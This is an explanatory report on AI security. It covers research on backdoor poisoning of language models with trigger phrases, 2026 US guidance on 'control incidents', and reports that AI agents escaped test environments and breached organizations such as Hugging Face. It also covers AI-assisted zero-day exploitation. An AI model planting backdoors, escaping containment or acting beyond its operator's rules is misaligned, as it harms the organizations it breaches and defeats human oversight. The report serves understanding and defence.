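Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or weights. Half were trained on an amount of text proportional to their size, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half were smaller models trained on half or double the proportional amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned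 documents into the clean text. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and random gibberish. The attack succeeded if a model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

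Another experiment in the same study is closer to the aircraft-parts company's situation. The researchers further trained a finished model on examples that taught it to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. In both experiments the clean data was mixed in with the poison. When the researchers continued training on clean data afterwards, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened. This gives some support to the idea that a model can forget a backdoor, but much less to the idea that clean examples can cancel out poisoned ones by outnumbering them.

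The study has limits. Thirteen billion parameters is small for a language model, and writing gibberish is a simple behavior. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into a usable assistant. Anthropic notes that more complex attacks, such as making a model write insecure code, have already proved harder. Gibberish should also be fairly easy to spot with the screening tools the agencies recommend, but fluent, false text would be harder.

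Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the model. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data. Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots are two ways to do that. But neither study tested an attack all the way from a public website to a deployed assistant.

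Later work studied poisoning in security automation, which matters more to the NSA's readers. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) demonstrates poisoned models that misclassify security alerts. A defender who relies on such a model could miss an intrusion and attribute the failure to an ordinary mistake.

### A new name and an unsettled place in the agency

The NSA kept publishing on AI after Luber left. Its news archive lists guidance from December 2025 on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power plants. The Five Eyes statement on AI and cyber risk followed in June 2026, and the advisory on distillation came out in September.

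Soon afterwards, the center changed its name to the Super Intelligence Security Center. The agency's website menu still showed the old name on an announcement about quantum-resistant encryption from around the end of September (NSA, 2026), but a press release of 20 October used the new one. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's preferred term for AI, according to Johnson (2026). The new name therefore doesn't mean that the center now focuses on machines smarter than people.

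A reorganization of the whole agency may affect the center more. In September 2026, anonymous sources told Matishak that the NSA would replace its directorates, including the one Luber led, with five mission centers for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence (Matishak, 2026, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*). The mission centers were to be fully working by January 2027, with the start expected in October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*). Nakasone called the overhaul "probably necessary" but said the outcome would depend on how the agency carried it out (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'*).

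Matishak found it unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the AI security unit. The NSA's web page still lists the unit there. Nakasone founded the unit there because he saw AI security as a branch of cybersecurity. With separate mission centers for cybersecurity and AI, someone will have to decide again where AI security belongs. Luber has made no known public comment on the new name or the reorganization.

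### When nobody attacked the system

In October 2026 the center published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, joint guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA. It is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents (models that can take actions on their own) on long tasks with little human supervision. The guidance followed a summer in which, Johnson reported, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations. One of the intrusions was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

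The ten practices are voluntary, like the guidance from Luber's time. They cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. The agencies want developers to give agents only the access they need, watch what they do, keep evidence, be able to shut them down, and tell the government and anyone affected about incidents. They also recommend outside auditors.

The April 2024 guidance also called for many of these measures, including limited access, listed network connections and logs. At the time, the agencies wanted the aircraft-parts company to isolate a new model in case a supplier or an intruder had tampered with it. In 2026 they want developers to contain agents even if nobody has tampered with them, and to expect those agents to find and exploit weak spots in the controls.

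The guidance from Luber's tenure covered some accidental harms, such as drift, bias and duplicates in the data, which make a model less accurate. The 2026 practices concern what the agencies call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules and that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. According to NIST, NSA and CISA, a system is the target in a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source in a control incident.

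They exclude actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor, because in those cases somebody instructed the agent. Suppose the aircraft-parts company's model became an agent that could send email, and it sent drawings to an outsider. If it was following an instruction hidden in a maintenance record, that would be an attack of the kind the earlier guidance covers. If it had chosen on its own to send them as the quickest way to finish a task, that would be a control incident. The company would see the same email leaving its network in both cases, and would need the agent's logs to tell them apart.

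The definition of AI security on the center's web page, which is mostly about attackers, has not caught up with this change.

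## Luber on AI in cyberattack and defense, 2024 to 2026

The guidance from Luber's tenure is about protecting AI systems. While in office, he said very little about attackers using AI to break into ordinary networks.

### The threats he named in 2024

On 8 May 2024, about three weeks after the guidance on deploying AI systems came out, Luber appeared at the RSA Conference with Rob Joyce, his predecessor as director. He worried most about the point "when cyber can turn to physical", according to HealthITSecurity's *NSA leadership discusses critical infrastructure cyber threats* (2024), and gave overflowing water as a small example. He was also concerned about Volt Typhoon, and he called ransomware a national security problem, citing the attacks on Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare. HealthITSecurity reported nothing about AI from the session, but it writes for hospital IT staff and may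 have left out any discussion of it.

AI had just as small a place in his account of recent history. When a host of the NSA podcast asked what had changed in cyberspace over ten years, Luber named the scope and scale of state hacking and the rise of ransomware gangs and hacktivists.

### Why he thought perimeter defense fails

Luber said much more about flaws in perimeter devices, the firewalls, routers and remote-access gateways between a private network and the internet. On the podcast he counted nine major flaws discovered since January, and said that relying on such devices alone was "not a good plan". In his Cyber Focus interview, released that October, he put the number at over a dozen, in products from many manufacturers.

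A remote-access gateway has to accept connections from outside, so anyone on the internet can probe it. One flaw is enough to let in an intruder, who can then go almost anywhere if the network trusts everyone inside it. Such flaws were turning up in many makers' products, so switching brands would not have helped much.

Luber supported efforts to get manufacturers to build safer devices, but told Cilluffo that Zero Trust, which limits movement inside the network, had to come next. His examples were strict control of identities and access, tags on sensitive data, small network segments, and the separation of office systems from those that run machinery. With these measures, an intruder who entered the aircraft-parts company's network through its remote-access gateway might reach a scheduling server but would need further permissions to open the drawings. Each attempt would give the company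 another chance to notice the intruder.

Google's data for 2025 support him on perimeter devices. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 43 zero-days that attackers exploited in business products that year, 21 of them in security and networking products. They tied 14 of the year's zero-days to devices at the network's edge and think the real number is higher, because most such devices can't run the software that detects intruders on ordinary computers.

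Luber did not connect this argument with AI in 2024, but it matters more if AI speeds up attackers. In October 2026, Otto reported, Paul Nakasone cited figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that the time intruders take to move from the first machine to others fell from hours in 2018 to an average of 29 minutes by 2025. Nakasone attributed the drop to AI, though the figures alone don't show the cause. At that speed, a security team that reviews overnight alerts in the morning is far too late. A barrier between network segments works even if nobody has seen an alert, but it is much less useful against an intruder who has stolen an administrator's credentials, because the network will treat them as the administrator.

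### A look back in March 2026

At the RSA Conference in March 2026, Luber looked back on three predictions he had made in 2024 about how AI could change hacking, according to the trade publication Inside Defense. Public sources don't identify the predictions or where he first made them, and neither the NSA podcast nor the Cilluffo interview contains such a list, so it is hard to judge how accurate they were.

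Joyce's remarks at the same conference are better documented. *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* (2026), on his own Joyce Cyber website, summarizes his talk about an operation reported by Anthropic, in which hackers backed by the Chinese government used the company's Claude model. They split an attack into steps and built a system of AI agents to carry it out from start to finish. Joyce concluded that it had worked.

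### The zero-day argument

Luber made his most substantial recorded argument about AI and hacking on 5 August 2026 at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, where he and Joyce were on a panel run by World Wide Technology.

According to Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026), Luber said that five years earlier, zero-days were mainly a tool of well-funded states. Ransomware gangs generally used publicly known flaws that their victims had failed to patch. "I think that's changed," Luber said. He argued that as advanced capabilities spread, ransomware groups could acquire more undisclosed exploits and use them more freely.

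Luber's argument assumes that gangs avoided zero-days because they were too expensive or too hard to find, though Nextgov does not report him saying so. If that is true, AI could change their behavior a great deal. A state that has spent heavily on a zero-day uses it sparingly because each use risks exposing the flaw and prompting a patch, but a gang that can find another cheaply has less reason to hold back. Gangs may also have ignored zero-days because unpatched servers and weak passwords already gave them all the victims they could handle. In that case, cheaper zero-days would matter less than Luber expects.

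It is also unclear how much he was claiming about the present. He said "I think that's changed", which describes something that has already happened, but Nextgov's paraphrase of the rest is about what gangs could do. Jamison (2026), in *Former NSA Cyber Leaders Warn AI Is Accelerating Offensive Cyber Operations*, gives only the more cautious version, but doesn't settle the matter because it relies on Nextgov's report. There is much better evidence on whether AI can find new flaws than on whether criminals are already using more of them.

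### AI can find new flaws

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some of their safeguards loosened. The test agent escaped its closed environment and entered Hugging Face's network, where it reached internal datasets and credentials and moved through parts of the company's infrastructure. At least one of the flaws it exploited was previously unknown, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face said an autonomous agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end", as quoted in Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

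On the panel, Joyce called it the most consequential hack since the Morris Worm, a self-spreading program that disrupted thousands of computers on the early internet in 1988. He said he had been wrong to expect language models to help hackers mainly with phishing emails and faked media.

Security executives had been describing the same ability for months. In March, Otto (2026) reported in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* that Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos thought AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them.

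No criminal took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and one of the models behind the agent was an internal research prototype. Luber's argument therefore also depends on how quickly the ability to carry out such attacks spreads. Experts quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) expected openly available models to match that ability within months. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told Axios that removing such a model's safeguards was "trivial". If they are right, restrictions on the best commercial models will delay criminal gangs only briefly.

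### What criminals have actually used

Charrier and colleagues provide the best numbers on criminal use. They counted flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public, but could attribute only some of them to a particular kind of group.

| Year | Zero-days exploited | Attributed to China-linked espionage groups | Attributed to financially motivated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 12 | 10 |
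| 2024 | 78 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 | 90 | At least 10 | 9 |

Criminal use of zero-days nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, which fits Luber's account. But it only returned to roughly its 2023 level, and just two of the nine zero-days criminals used in 2025 reportedly led to ransomware. The division he described was also less sharp than he suggested. The criminal group FIN11, or hackers associated with it, used zero-days in 2021 and in three of the next four years.

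Some individual cases fit his argument better than the totals do. In the summer of 2025, extortionists exploited Oracle's business software weeks before Oracle had a patch, then emailed executives at many organizations claiming to have stolen their data. Charrier and colleagues also saw UNC2165, a group that overlaps with the Russian crime ring Evil Corp, break in with a zero-day, which they had not seen it do before. They did not attribute either case to AI, and in their summary they discuss AI mostly as a forecast for 2026. States were also losing their advantage for a reason unrelated to AI. Commercial spyware vendors sell access to customers who could not develop it themselves, and in 2025 Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to these vendors than to traditional state espionage groups.

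In May 2026, Google reported the first confirmed case of a criminal group using AI to write a zero-day exploit, which targeted a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The group planned to use the exploit on a mass scale, but its own mistakes probably got in the way, and the tool's maker has since patched the flaw. Luber was worried about this kind of attack, but this is only one case, and the attack apparently failed.

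Later reports show ransomware groups using AI but don't show that they used zero-days. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes hackers who targeted an estimated 62 organizations and had AI agents attack systems at the network's edge, with a human approving the work. The 84% figure in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) covers AI use in general, so it might include attacks by a gang that used AI only to write its emails.

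In *AI and Cybersecurity*, published in November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, instead emphasized that AI magnifies the reach and impact of traditional attacks. In one of its two main examples, from February 2026, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign. The attacker used stolen credentials to get into devices where passwords were weak and the owners had not turned on multifactor login. In the other, from June, attackers set up AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and refine ways of avoiding detection.

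GAO does not describe a zero-day in either example. Both examples support Luber's broader point that AI lets more people carry out serious attacks, but the February attacker needed only the kind of neglected security that gangs were already exploiting in 2021. Multifactor login, which the April 2024 guidance recommended, would probably have protected the aircraft-parts company from that attacker better than any defense against unknown flaws.

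Joyce's account at Black Hat was closer to GAO's. He said AI tools were getting much better at uncovering years of neglected problems, such as outdated software and default passwords, but were not necessarily inventing new techniques.

### Machine speed and the defender's window

Joyce was more worried about speed. "The attackers are coming at machine-speed," he said. AI agents can look for openings around the clock, while defenders still depend on people to review alerts and approve updates.

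Companies usually test a patch before installing it everywhere, because a faulty one can take down their systems, as a CrowdStrike update did in 2024. Joyce thought attackers could now exploit a newly disclosed flaw before the testing was finished, so he said organizations should "blindly accept" manufacturers' patches for devices facing the internet and risk an outage. Skipping the tests seems reasonable for a firewall, provided the company still checks the manufacturer's signature, which takes seconds. It doesn't protect against the zero-days that worried Luber, because a manufacturer can't patch a flaw it doesn't know about. Until the manufacturer learns of the flaw, the company has to rely on limiting the intruder's movement, as Luber had recommended in 2024.

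Giving machines more decisions also has risks. GAO's policy options include requiring a person to authorize consequential actions that an AI security tool initiates. This would guard against a tool wrongly shutting down a hospital's network, but would bring back some of the delay Joyce wants to remove.

Nakasone was more optimistic in October 2026, when he described a temporary "defender's window" in which adversaries had not yet used AI's full capacity against critical infrastructure. But in August he had called the Hugging Face intrusion an "inflection point" and asked how defense could start to catch up. The two statements are compatible if defenders have good tools but have not yet used them, which would also fit Joyce's complaint.

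Experts consulted by the National Academies put the stages in the opposite order. They expect AI to favor attackers in the near term and perhaps defenders later, if defenders invest enough (Galvin, 2026, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*). *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), an earlier survey, collected nine arguments for each side and found the field too varied for a single answer. GAO notes that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defense.

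Other specialists doubted that AI had changed the basics of defense. Johnson (2026) reported in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that experts thought established security and policy measures could largely control the risks. Most people Nextgov/FCW interviewed at the Las Vegas conferences also rejected the idea that autonomous agents had made existing defenses obsolete.

All three former officials now have business interests in the subject. Luber has his consultancy and advises World Wide Technology, which ran the Black Hat panel. Joyce is a venture partner at DataTribe, a firm that invests in cybersecurity companies, according to RSA Conference's *State of the Hack 2024* (2024). Nakasone sits on the board of OpenAI, whose agent broke into Hugging Face. Companies that sell security or AI stand to gain if customers believe attackers are getting faster or defenders have little time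 to act. The warnings may still be right, but these interests are a good reason to give more weight to Google's counts and GAO's cases than to the speakers' impressions. Google sells security products too, but its counts rest on specific flaws that others can examine.
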